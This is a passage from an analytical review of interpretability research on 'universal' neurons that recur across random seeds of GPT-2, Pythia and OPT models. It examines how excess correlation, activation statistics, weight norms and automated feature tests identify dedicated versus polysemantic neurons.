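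The subtraction can also exclude neurons that recur. No neuron with a baseline above 0.5 can pass, even if it has a perfect copy in all four models. Suppose the 4,096 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 medium are uncorrelated, and one of them is a perfect copy of a neuron in model a. If they all vary equally, the best rotated unit correlates with the copy at about 0.06. But the random matrix mixes raw activations, so a neuron with large activations has more weight in every mixture. Once the copy accounts for about 2.5% of the layer's variance, roughly 100 times an equal share, the baseline reaches 0.5 and the perfect match no longer counts. A feature that many neurons in a layer share would raise the baseline in a similar way. Excess correlation may therefore miss some neurons that carry very common or strongly represented features, and the theory expects these neurons to be dedicated. Shi, Han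 and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the baseline may grow with model size and so lower the share of universal neurons in larger models.

### How many neurons pass

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

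Gurnee and colleagues give a count only for GPT-2 medium, so the other two counts are calculated from their percentages. They report 1.23% for GPT-2 medium in both the preprint and the version published in June 2024, but their count of 1,253 out of 98,304 is 1.27%. The difference between the two GPT-2 sizes is much larger than this discrepancy, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size, since Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small and a much lower percentage.

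These shares depend on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold" above which a neuron is universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-2 small in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* and found that moving the threshold by 0.1 in either direction roughly doubled or halved the share. Gurnee and colleagues also became more cautious about what the low share means. In the preprint they describe it as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of a network's behaviour, but in the published version they drop that remark and say only that 1 to 5% of neurons pass "a certain threshold".

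Neurons that match well in one seed tend to match well in the others. For each neuron in GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found its best correlation with a neuron in each of the four models, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest of these values. The gap averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. The average for universal neurons is more informative, because a neuron with no good match in any model has little room for a gap. With that average, at most about one universal neuron in six can have a gap as large as 0.6, as in the example with a missing counterpart.

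The small average gap over all neurons doesn't rule out neurons that match in only some seeds. Up to 8% of all neurons, or about 8,000, could have a gap of 0.6 or more without pushing the average above 0.049. That is several times the number of universal neurons. One would expect such partial matches if chance decided which features got a clean neuron, so it would be useful to know how many there are.

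A comparison with results from Nandan and colleagues suggests that partial matches are not the main pattern. They scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four, so a neuron needed a counterpart in only one other model to pass. At the 0.5 threshold, 5.71% of neurons in GPT-2 small passed, compared with 4.16% under the averaged score. If matches in different seeds were unrelated, far fewer neurons would pass under the averaged score. The comparison is rough because Nandan and colleagues used an earlier point in training and 5 million tokens instead of 100 million.

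Gurnee and colleagues also found that a neuron's best match in another model tends to lie at a similar depth. They searched all layers and counted, for each layer of model a, how often the best match lay in each layer of the other models. They included every neuron in this count, not just the universal ones, so correlations well below the threshold seem to reflect some real similarity too. They suggest comparing only nearby layers in larger models, which could reduce the computation. In GPT-2 medium, comparing each layer with its counterpart and that layer's immediate neighbours would leave 70 of the 576 pairs of layers.

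### Earlier matching in image models

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of searching for the best-correlated neuron from work on image models, where Li and colleagues had used it on their four classifiers in 2015. When Li and colleagues compared two of these classifiers, 17%, 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% of units in convolutional layers one to five had no match above a correlation of 0.5. Even the fourth layer, with 8% of its units matched, had a larger share of matches than GPT-2, but Li and colleagues did not subtract a baseline and needed a match in only one other network. They suggested that units that do match are "important enough, independent enough, or privileged enough in some other way" for different networks to relearn them. They did not test this suggestion, which is close to the later prediction about importance.

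They also tried pairing the units one to one. Most strong matches stayed the same, but where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one pairs were often much worse. One possible reason is that one network uses six units for a group of related features, such as those of faces, while another uses five, so the sixth has no partner. Gurnee and colleagues did not require one-to-one pairs, so several neurons in model a can match the same neuron in model b, and the 1,253 universal neurons may correspond to fewer distinct neurons in model b.

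Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, show how this kind of matching can mislead when networks differ in width. Suppose two networks have three neurons each, with none in common, and a third has copies of all six. Each small network then matches the large one perfectly, even though the small ones don't match each other. This matters less when comparing GPT-2 models of the same size than when comparing models of different sizes.

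Whether neurons in image models appear to converge across seeds depends on the comparison. Brown and colleagues paired neurons one to one and found that trained networks mostly matched each other worse than untrained ones did. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed how well they matched. Khosla and Williams instead compared trained networks with rotated versions of themselves. ResNet20 image classifiers from different seeds resembled each other more in their original neuron axes than after a random rotation, and the resemblance faded gradually as the rotation increased. These results are compatible, because neurons can match better than random mixtures do and still be far from identical. The GPT-2 study also uses a rotated baseline, so a high excess correlation shows that the neuron axes matter, not that training made the models more alike.

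In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for shared neurons in eight image models that differed in much more than their seed, with various architectures and tasks, including classifiers and image generators. They correlated activations over 1,600 generated images and kept pairs in which each neuron was among the other's five nearest neighbours. They typically found around 50 shared concepts, from object parts to colours and contours. Unlike the rule for GPT-2, theirs requires a match in both directions, but it ranks candidates instead of requiring a minimum correlation, so it gives no comparable share of universal neurons. Dravid and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families.

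### What a match implies

To see how much a high correlation between two neurons reveals about their features, suppose each neuron's activation is a sum of independent features that contribute equally to its variance. The correlation is then the number of features the neurons share, divided by the square root of the product of their feature counts. The last column below assumes a baseline of 0.1.

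| Neuron in model a | Best counterpart | Correlation | Excess correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | 1 | 0.9 |
| F + G | F + G | 1 | 0.9 |
| F | F + G | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| F + G | F + H | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| F | F + G + H + J | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The second row shows that even a perfect match does not prove that a neuron is dedicated. In the published version of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues argue that such cases should be rare. If unrelated features are about equally likely to land on any neuron, two models will hardly ever produce the same mixture. If each neuron has two random features out of 10,000, there are about 50 million possible pairs, so the chance that a given pair recurs among another model's 98,304 neurons is about 1 in 500. The pair would also have to recur in several models. For larger mixtures, the chance is negligible.

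This argument is convincing for random mixtures, but the toy models suggested that the data can favour the same mixtures in every seed. The argument also covers only identical mixtures, and two neurons can match without being identical. If the same feature accounts for 80% of each neuron's variance and the rest comes from unrelated features, the neurons still correlate at 0.8.

Rare features are especially easy to overlook. Suppose one neuron responds to F and G and another to F and H, always with an activation of 1. If F is present on 5% of tokens but G and H on only 0.1% each, the neurons correlate at 0.98, because G and H contribute so little variance. A match is therefore better evidence that two neurons share their main feature than that they respond to no others. Within a single model, Gurnee and colleagues found many universal neurons that seemed to duplicate each other but had clearly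 different weights. Their possible explanations include that these neurons agree on common features and differ on rarer ones, or that they compute the same feature with independent errors, which the model can average out. The evidence does not settle which is right.

A dedicated neuron can also fail to match. If another seed puts F on a neuron with three other equally strong features, the correlation drops to 0.5, below the threshold. The same can happen if another model splits French text among four neurons, each responding to a different kind of French text. If the four kinds are equally common and fairly rare, the best single match for a French neuron is again about 0.5. The four neurons together would reproduce the French neuron exactly, but the method considers only one candidate at a time. Li and colleagues found signs of such splitting in image classifiers. In the second layer, they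 could predict a unit's activation from an average of 2.5 units in another network nearly as well as from the whole layer.

If a dedicated neuron also represents one other equally strong feature, the correlation is 0.71, which still passes with any baseline below about 0.2. Occasional collisions of two features, as in the model of incidental polysemanticity, therefore can't by themselves explain why so few neurons in GPT-2 pass. Most neurons must mix more than two features, divide them differently from seed to seed, or represent features that have no similar neuron in the other models.

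The method can also favour dedicated neurons with common features over those with rare ones. Suppose two neurons in different models both have an activation of 1 when their shared feature is present, plus unrelated background fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the feature is present on 5% of tokens, the neurons correlate at 0.95. If it is present on 0.1%, the background makes up most of the variance and the correlation falls to 0.29, although both neurons are equally dedicated. A stronger response can offset this, since an activation of 5 raises the rare feature's correlation to 0.91. This bias could therefore partly explain a finding that universal neurons are active often, but not a finding that they are active rarely.

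## Activation and weight statistics of the recurring neurons

Universal neurons are active on fewer tokens than most other neurons in their layer. This seems to be evidence against the prediction that dedicated neurons represent common features, but that depends on how well a neuron's activation frequency indicates how common its features are.

### How universal neurons differ from their neighbours

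Gurnee and colleagues computed the statistics below for every neuron in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. They then ranked each universal neuron against the other neurons in its layer.

| Statistic | Universal neurons, relative to their layer |
|---|---|
| Squared length of the input weights plus that of the output weights | Large |
| Input bias | Strongly negative |
| Mean pre-activation | Strongly negative |
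| Activation frequency | Low |
| Skew of the pre-activation | Very high |
| Kurtosis of the pre-activation | Very high |
| Cosine similarity between input and output weights | High |

The other neurons usually have a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, found a similar division in Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, although they did not compare seeds. Most neurons had a roughly Gaussian distribution before the activation function, and a small group had a strongly non-Gaussian one.

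The rows of the table are not all separate findings. GELU gives a positive output exactly when its input is positive, so a negative bias lowers both the mean pre-activation and the activation frequency. Skew and kurtosis depend only on the direction of the input weights, not on their length or the bias, because both measures subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. A typical universal neuron therefore reads a direction along which most tokens have similar values and a few stand out, amplifies it, and has a high activation threshold.

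Gurnee and colleagues report these comparisons as percentiles within a layer. A neuron at the 10th percentile for activation frequency is active less often than about 90% of its layer. Percentiles put three models and several statistics on one scale, but they don't show how large the differences are. If every neuron in a layer were active on 18 to 22% of tokens, a neuron at the lowest percentile would still be active on 18% of them.

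Percentiles also remove differences between layers. Suppose the typical neuron is active on 40% of tokens in one layer and on 10% in another. A neuron active on 30% of tokens would rank low in the first layer, while one active on 15% would rank high in the second. If most universal neurons were in the first layer, they could be more active than the average neuron in the model and still have low percentiles. For GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues also plot the actual values layer by layer, which avoids both problems for that model.

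### Why mixing makes a neuron look Gaussian

Skew and kurtosis are informative because adding up many independent features brings a distribution closer to a Gaussian. Take a neuron whose pre-activation is 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of tokens that contain the feature. Then

skew = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

kurtosis = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

A feature present on 1% of tokens has a skew of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. If the neuron adds up n independent features of this kind with equal weights, the third central moment, an unscaled measure of lopsidedness, grows by a factor of n. The cube of the standard deviation grows by a factor of n√n. Skew is the first divided by the second, so it falls by a factor of √n. A similar calculation shows that the gap between the kurtosis and 3 shrinks by a factor of n.

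| Features that drive the neuron | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1, present on 1% of tokens | 9.8 | 98.0 |
| 2, each on 1% | 7.0 | 50.5 |
| 10, each on 1% | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| 100, each on 1% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10, each on 0.1% | 10.0 | 102.5 |
| 1, on 20% | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 1, on 50% | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Gurnee and colleagues say one would expect monosemantic neurons to have high skew and kurtosis, and the first four rows support this. A neuron's activations look nearly Gaussian when it mixes many moderately common features, but not when it has only one. The single-feature neuron still looks non-Gaussian with some background noise. If a feature present on 1% of tokens accounts for only half of a neuron's variance and Gaussian noise accounts for the rest, the skew is still 3.5 and the kurtosis 27.

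The last three rows show that the statistics can't distinguish a dedicated neuron from a mixture of very rare features. Ten unrelated features, each present on 0.1% of tokens, give almost the same skew and kurtosis as one feature present on 1%. Recurrence helps here, because random mixtures rarely recur. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it fairly likely that a typical universal neuron has either one main feature or a mixture that the data makes likely in every seed.

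High skew and kurtosis also miss neurons dedicated to common features, so they are better at identifying neurons dedicated to fairly rare features than dedicated neurons in general. A perfectly dedicated neuron has a kurtosis close to that of a Gaussian if its feature is present on 20% of tokens, and no skew if its feature is present on half of them. A Gaussian shape also doesn't prove that a neuron mixes features, because a single graded property, such as how formal a text is, could vary in a roughly Gaussian way.

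### Do universal neurons carry common features?

A neuron's activation frequency depends on all the features it carries. Suppose a shared neuron is active whenever any of 50 independent features is present, and each is present on 1% of tokens. The neuron is then active on about 40% of tokens. A neuron dedicated to a feature that is present on 5% of tokens is active on only 5%, about an eighth as often, even though its feature is five times as common as any of the shared neuron's features.

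The low activation frequency of universal neurons is therefore compatible with the density prediction but does not support it, since neurons dedicated to rare features would also be active on few tokens.

Even a dedicated neuron's activation frequency can be far from the density of its feature. Suppose the pre-activation averages −2.5 without the feature and +2.5 with it, and other influences add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. The neuron is then active on 95% of tokens with the feature and 4.8% of tokens without it. If the feature is present on 1% of tokens, the neuron is active on 5.7% of all tokens, and only about one in six of its active tokens contains the feature. The activation frequency of a near-Gaussian neuron depends only on how many standard deviations its mean lies above or below zero. A neuron whose mean is one standard deviation below zero is active on 16%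 of tokens, whatever features it carries.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare features instead of neurons. They would need:

- a list of features compiled without looking at single neurons, for instance from human labels or from the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns
- the share of tokens on which each feature is present, counted on the same text
- a record of which features have a dedicated neuron in every seed
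- an estimate of how much each feature affects the loss when it occurs, so that they could compare features with similar effects

If the density prediction is right, features with dedicated neurons should be more common than equally consequential features without them. Gurnee and colleagues do not make this comparison. They label many properties of tokens in order to sort universal neurons, but they do not check which properties have no universal neuron.

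A rougher comparison is possible within single models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict over 100 features from only a few neurons at a time, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Properties of a whole passage, such as being in French or being Go code, often had a neuron that seemed to respond to nothing else. For the 21 compound words they tested, including "social security", they found many neurons in early layers that distinguished a compound almost perfectly from its separate words, but these neurons also responded to a great variety of unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost completely from the other word combinations they observed.

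Presumably more tokens are in French than end the phrase "social security", so this contrast fits the density prediction. But the two kinds of feature differ in other ways that could explain it. A token can complete only one two-word phrase, so two such phrases never interfere by occurring together, and they could share neurons even if both were common. A phrase is also either present or absent, whereas recognising French may require many small pieces of evidence, which makes a weak French signal easy to confuse with interference from another feature. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that passage-level features affect the loss enough to merit a neuron each. The contrast therefore cannot separate the effect of density from that of importance or co-occurrence.

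They add that even an important, common feature probably seldom occurs with certain rare features, and could share a neuron with them. If so, a high density makes sharing with other common features harmful but still allows sharing with rare ones.

### The most active neurons do not recur

Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons active on nearly all tokens have low excess correlations and so are not universal, although they might seem the best place to look for neurons dedicated to common features. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. Almost all have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, with cosine similarities that approach a floor of about −0.8. The researchers had not expected such a strong relationship and list it among the results they do not fully understand.

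When such a neuron is active, it subtracts from the token's vector some of the component that it reads. This suggests an explanation, which the paper does not test. Because GELU barely changes large positive inputs, a group of neurons that stay well above zero acts nearly linearly:

joint output ≈ W_out (W_in x + b)

Here W_in and W_out hold the input and output weights of the whole group. Rotating the group, by replacing W_in with R W_in, b with R b and W_out with W_out Rᵀ, changes every neuron but leaves the joint output and the total weight penalty the same. If each neuron's output weights are the same negative multiple of its input weights, they still are after the rotation. Two seeds could therefore learn the same operation, with each neuron's input and output weights pointing in opposite directions, and have no matching neurons.

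If this explanation is right, a very common feature may have its own dimension without having its own neuron, because neuron axes differ from other directions only where the activation function bends. Researchers could test this by checking whether the most active neurons in different seeds span the same subspace. Until they do, the failure of those neurons to recur is weak evidence against the density prediction, which is mainly about dimensions.

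### Weight norm as a sign of importance

Gurnee and colleagues infer from the large weights of universal neurons that the neurons are important. The models were trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, so a neuron should keep large weights only if they reduce the loss enough to make up for the penalty.

A short derivation makes the argument more precise. Let w contain all of a neuron's input and output weights, and suppose training minimises the loss L plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the decay. When training has converged, the gradient of L with respect to w equals −λw. Shrinking all the weights by 1% then raises L by about

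0.01 × λ‖w‖²

The squared norm is therefore proportional to the harm caused by slightly weakening the neuron. This supports using weight norm as a measure of importance, but there are three complications.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent. AdamW, a standard optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's gradient by its typical size but does not divide the weight decay by it. A neuron that is rarely active tends to receive small gradients, so under AdamW it can keep large weights while contributing less to the loss. Since universal neurons are active less often than their neighbours, their weight norms may exaggerate their importance.

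The norms also come from processed weights. Before the MLP receives a token's vector, layer normalisation rescales it and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Gurnee and colleagues fold these gains into the input weights, which makes it easier to compare what neurons do. But weight decay acts on the original weights, so a neuron that draws mainly on entries with large gains can have a large effective norm without a large penalty.

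Finally, the harm from a slight weakening need not match the harm from complete removal, which ablation measures more directly.

Gurnee and colleagues used the same argument to search for important neurons in GPT-2 medium and inspected those with the largest norms. Most responded to the marker that opens a text, and the researchers found them "relatively uninteresting". The neuron with the 15th largest norm was an exception, as it affects how confident the model is. This result counts against using large weights to find informative features. It counts less against the claim that large norms indicate importance, because an uninteresting neuron can still matter to the model. Attention heads in these models often put all their attention on the opening marker, so neurons that respond to it could have large effects. The marker is also rare, at about one token in 512 if each sequence has that length,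 so large weights do not show that a neuron responds to a common feature.

Results from larger models make weight size look less reliable. Sawmya and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons with the least Gaussian pre-activation distributions and those with the largest average weights. They then removed most of the weights from 3% of the neurons in each MLP layer of Llama-3-8B. This did more damage when they chose the least Gaussian neurons than when they chose those with the largest weights, so in this experiment the pre-activation distribution was a better guide to a neuron's importance than weight size. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because average weight size in one layer is a different measure from the combined norm of input and output weights.

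### Large weights and negative biases as signs of superposition

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) treat large input weights and negative biases as signs of superposition. This seems to conflict with the later study, in which neurons that look monosemantic have the same properties.

Their reasoning starts from a construction in which n features, exactly one of them present at a time, share two dimensions. The feature directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius α, and each of n ReLU neurons uses one of these directions as its input weights. When a neuron's own feature is present, its input before the bias is α². When a neighbouring feature is present, the input is α² cos(2π/n). For the neuron to output 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, it needs

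α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

b = −α² cos(2π/n)

As n grows, neighbouring directions become harder to tell apart, and the weights and bias have to grow to compensate.

| Features in two dimensions | Length of the input weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

Gurnee and colleagues then multiplied the norm of each neuron's input weights by its bias in all seven Pythia models. The early layers differed strikingly from the others, in the direction the construction predicts. The researchers thought this result and the compound-word neurons suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses far more superposition than the rest. They acknowledged that something else might explain the weights, and that other forms of superposition might not produce this pattern.

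The details of the construction largely resolve the conflict. It has as many neurons as features, and each neuron responds to exactly one feature. Only the two-dimensional input is in superposition, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. A dedicated neuron needs large weights and a negative bias to pick one feature out of a crowded input, and a polysemantic neuron needs them for the same reason to pick out several rare features. The combination therefore indicates that a neuron detects sparse features in the presence of interference, but not how many.

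The two studies also differ in that the 2023 paper compares whole layers, whereas the percentiles for universal neurons compare neurons within a layer, which removes any difference between layers. The two results can therefore both be true. Early layers could have large weights and negative biases overall because they contain many polysemantic phrase detectors, while the universal neurons in each layer have even larger weights and more negative biases than their neighbors.

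### Non-Gaussian neurons as "entangled"

Sawmya and colleagues interpret unusual distributions differently. They scale each neuron's pre-activations to mean 0 and variance 1 and measure the Wasserstein distance to a standard Gaussian, which is the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They call the neurons with the largest distances "Wasserstein neurons" and describe them as highly entangled, a word that usually suggests several features on one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues associate strongly non-Gaussian distributions with neurons that have only one feature.

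The disagreement is mostly about the word "entangled", which Sawmya and colleagues use for a neuron that maps similar inputs to very different outputs. They assume that all neurons are polysemantic to some degree, so they do not test whether Wasserstein neurons carry more features than others. To measure entanglement, they take pairs of inputs, divide the difference between the neuron's outputs by the distance between the inputs, after scaling both, and average the ratios. This average correlates closely with the Wasserstein distance.

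A dedicated neuron can score highly on both measures. A good detector should give very different outputs for two inputs that differ only in whether they contain its feature. By direct calculation, a noise-free neuron dedicated to one feature has a Wasserstein distance of 0.85 if the feature is present on 1% of tokens and 0.54 if it is present on half of them. The neuron that Sawmya and colleagues use to illustrate entanglement in Llama-2-7B has a distance of 0.524, compared with 0.050 for a randomly chosen neuron.

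Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, found four of these neurons in an early layer of Pythia-1.4B that each separate one kind of token from the others: "and", punctuation, numbers, and determiners such as "the". Many of the neurons seem to make one coherent distinction, which is closer to the usual idea of a monosemantic neuron than to a mixture of unrelated features. These examples do not rule out that the neurons also represent other, rarer features.

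Wasserstein neurons and universal neurons may still be different groups. Kong and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B by Wasserstein distance, absolute skew and kurtosis. Depending on the layer, 39% to 69% of the top 1% by distance were also in the top 1% by skew, but only 15% to 44% were in the top 1% by kurtosis. Kurtosis depends heavily on rare extreme values, whereas the Wasserstein distance can also be large when a distribution has two broad peaks. The distance can therefore pick out neurons dedicated to common features, which skew and kurtosis tend to miss. Kong and colleagues did not test whether Wasserstein neurons recur across seeds.

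To test what the neurons do, they took the top 1% of neurons in each layer by Wasserstein distance, set all negative pre-activations to zero and left positive ones unchanged. They measured how often the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a minimally different ungrammatical one, where chance is 50%. On one such benchmark, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 55.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.6% to 54.6% in Mistral 7B, but only from 84.8% to 78.6% in Qwen3 8B.

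For comparison, they applied the same change to the most Gaussian 40% of neurons in each layer of Llama, which was enough to worsen its overall predictions by about as much. Accuracy on the grammar benchmark did not fall, but average accuracy on eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension fell by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 when they changed the Wasserstein neurons. In Llama, the extra errors from changing the Wasserstein neurons were concentrated on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, which are among the most common kinds of token.

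These results show a further weakness in using activation frequency as a stand-in for density. Kong and colleagues examined the ten pairs of tokens that one neuron in Pythia-1.4B separated most strongly, relative to how similar the inputs were. In eight of them, both pre-activations were negative. GELU turns −0.75 into −0.17 but −3 into −0.004, so a neuron can distinguish two tokens even when its activation is negative on both. Activation frequency counts it as inactive on both tokens. A neuron with a low activation frequency may therefore carry a feature that is present on a large share of tokens.

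## What the recurring neurons respond to

The activation statistics suggest that a typical universal neuron has one main feature, but they do not identify it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to classify them. The neurons they could classify respond to fairly simple things, such as a particular token, the token before it, the position in the text, a grammatical property or a type of text.

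### How a test scores a label

Each test uses a label that is true or false of every token, such as "contains a digit" or "is in capitals". Some labels come from the spelling of the tokens and others from spaCy, a program that tags parts of speech and grammatical roles. The score is the share of a neuron's variance that disappears once the label is known:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

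Here v is the neuron's activation, y is 1 when the label is true and 0 when it is false, and β is the share of tokens for which the label is true. Suppose a label is true of 1% of tokens, and the neuron's activation averages 2 on those tokens and 0 on the others, with a variance of 0.04 in each group. The difference between the two averages adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 2² = 0.0396 to the variance, for a total of 0.0796. The variance that remains once the label is known is 0.04, so the score is 1 − 0.04/0.0796, or about 0.50.

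That is a modest score for a neuron that separates the two groups almost perfectly, with means ten standard deviations apart. With the same means and variances, the score would be 0.90 for a label true of 10% of tokens and 0.09 for one true of 0.1%. The score is the squared correlation between the activation and the label, so the test favours common features, as do the correlations used for matching.

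A score of 0.50 can also arise without any background noise. A dedicated neuron might score 0.50 because it responds to only half of the labelled tokens, for example to plural nouns when the label covers all nouns and half of them are plural. A polysemantic neuron might get the same score because it responds equally to a second, unrelated feature that is just as common. Even a neuron that scores 0.99 may have a second feature that produces the same activation on one token in 10,000. A high score therefore identifies a neuron's main feature but doesn't prove that the neuron is dedicated to it.

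### The families and how well they fit

The last column of the table is this reference's own judgement, because Gurnee and colleagues do not measure how important any feature is.

| Family | Example | Typical depth | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | The word "on" | Mostly the first two layers | Good for common words, unclear for others |
| Alphabet | The letter "b", then tokens that start with it | Not reported separately | Unclear |
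| Previous token | The token before contains a comma | Mostly the fifth to seventh layers | Good: frequent and useful for grammar |
| Position | Active only in some stretches of the text | Mostly the first three layers | Good: every token has a position |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | All depths | Good: frequent and useful for grammar |
| Topic or context | Medical text, non-English text, places in Canada | Not reported | Mixed |

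Single-token neurons are the most common family that Gurnee and colleagues found. Each responds almost only to one word or word fragment. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and GPT-2 medium has 1,253 universal neurons, so at most about 2.5% of tokens could have their own universal neuron. If the density prediction is right, the tokens that have one should mostly be common. This would be one of the simplest tests of the prediction, because token frequencies are easy to count exactly, but the paper does not report it.

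Frequency alone may not explain these neurons. Two different tokens never occur at the same position, and the small autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues readily put such mutually exclusive features on one dimension. The model also has a vector for each token before the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these vectors cannot hold all the information the model needs about a token, and that the neurons act as an "extended" embedding with more capacity.

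Alphabet neurons are a subclass that responds most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found universal ones for 18 of the 26 English letters. The alphabet is useful here because it is a complete list of features, including those without a universal neuron. About 1% of neurons in GPT-2 medium are universal, but 69% of the letters have a universal neuron. The letters are not a random sample of features, since the researchers noticed this family because such neurons existed. Comparing the other eight letters with these 18 would show whether the eight are rarer, and whether they have no similar neuron in other seeds or one just below the threshold.

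The researchers discovered the previous-token family when they found a neuron that seemed to depend only on whether the previous token contained a comma. They then reran the single-token tests with every label shifted by one position and found many more. An MLP works on one token at a time, so attention must first bring in information about the previous token, which is consistent with the greater depth of these neurons. Syntax neurons occur at all depths. Commas, plurals and verb forms are common and constrain what can come next, so both families are roughly what one would expect from the theory.

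Topic and context neurons were the hardest to label. Gurnee and colleagues used the Pile's record of each text's source, along with topics that a statistical model extracted and the researchers named by hand. They say this leaves many interpretable neurons unclassified, but they don't give the number of these neurons or the total for each family. Without these counts, we cannot tell what share of the universal neurons carries frequent or plausibly important features.

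Context neurons seem to sit at different depths in different models. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found them mainly in the middle layers of Pythia models. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to the surrounding text. Gibson used only the model's weights and a single calibration text, and approximated the combined output of several attention heads by a linear summary of the context.

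A neuron for non-English text fits the importance prediction better than the density prediction. The GPT-2 models were trained on mostly English web pages, so the feature was rare in training. But it affects the prediction of nearly every word in the passages where it occurs, so its effect per occurrence is large. The researchers matched neurons by their correlations on the Pile, which includes collections of medical abstracts and European Parliament proceedings. Some context features may therefore be much more common in the Pile than in the training data.

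Neurons that respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America are harder to explain. In the quadratic model, a feature's importance v is its effect per occurrence times its density. A feature present on 0.05% of tokens would need 400 times the effect per occurrence of a feature present on 20% to have the same v. Knowing that a token names a Canadian place seems unlikely to matter that much. Such a neuron may carry a broader feature, such as text about Canada, or other features at lower activations. Before counting it as evidence against the theory, researchers would have to examine its whole range of activations and measure how much worse the model performs without it.

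In the published version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues argue that there is reason to expect universal neurons to carry important features, because toy models dedicate neurons to important features and the same features should be important in models trained on the same data. But this argument depends on the theory under test, so it cannot be evidence that the families carry important features.

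### Similar neurons in OPT models

The method for finding position neurons comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), a study of Meta's OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. For each neuron, the researchers computed the mutual information between whether it was active and the token's position, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They kept neurons whose mutual information was above 0.05.

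If the researchers used natural logarithms, a neuron active throughout one half of the text and never in the other would have a value of 0.69. One active on 66% of tokens in one half and 34% in the other would just pass the cut-off, so some neurons that pass may depend only partly on position. The researchers therefore also sorted the neurons by how sharply their activity changes with position. The clearest cases are active only in certain ranges of positions, whatever the text.

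Ten neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model have similar activation patterns, each shifted along the text relative to the next. Together they cover every position, and none is redundant. This complicates the idea of a dedicated neuron, because position could count as one feature spread over ten neurons or as ten features with one neuron each.

Voita and colleagues also trained new 125-million-parameter models on an open copy of GPT-2's training data. Strong position neurons appeared again, even in a model without built-in positional encoding. Neurons that switch on and off repeatedly along the text appeared only in the model with positional encoding, and only in the longest of three training runs. This is evidence that position neurons recur as a family, though the researchers did not match individual neurons across models.

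The larger OPT models have no such repeating neurons and rely on broader position patterns. In the toy models, extra capacity alone would not lead a network to give up a dedicated feature. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position, which would make a position feature less important.

OPT models also contain token detectors, which closely resemble GPT-2's single-token neurons. A neuron qualifies if it is active at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens is present, and if those tokens account for at least 95% of its activations. Meeting these thresholds is better evidence of dedication than a high variance score, because even weak activations on other tokens count against the neuron. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, most of which respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without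 a capital letter.

More than 80% of the detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens they detect. They seem to remove information about the current word while adding information about the next one. If GPT-2's single-token neurons do the same, that would also help explain why a model learns them even though it already has a vector for each token.

Larger OPT models have more detectors for single tokens and for three-token sequences, and the number of three-token sequences with a detector jumps at 30 billion parameters. This fits the theory, because in a model with more dimensions, a feature can be less important and still get its own dimension. Voita and colleagues suggest a related reason why the detectors are in the first half of the network. In their explanation, early layers represent simple patterns, which are limited in number, while later layers represent far more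 concepts than they have neurons.

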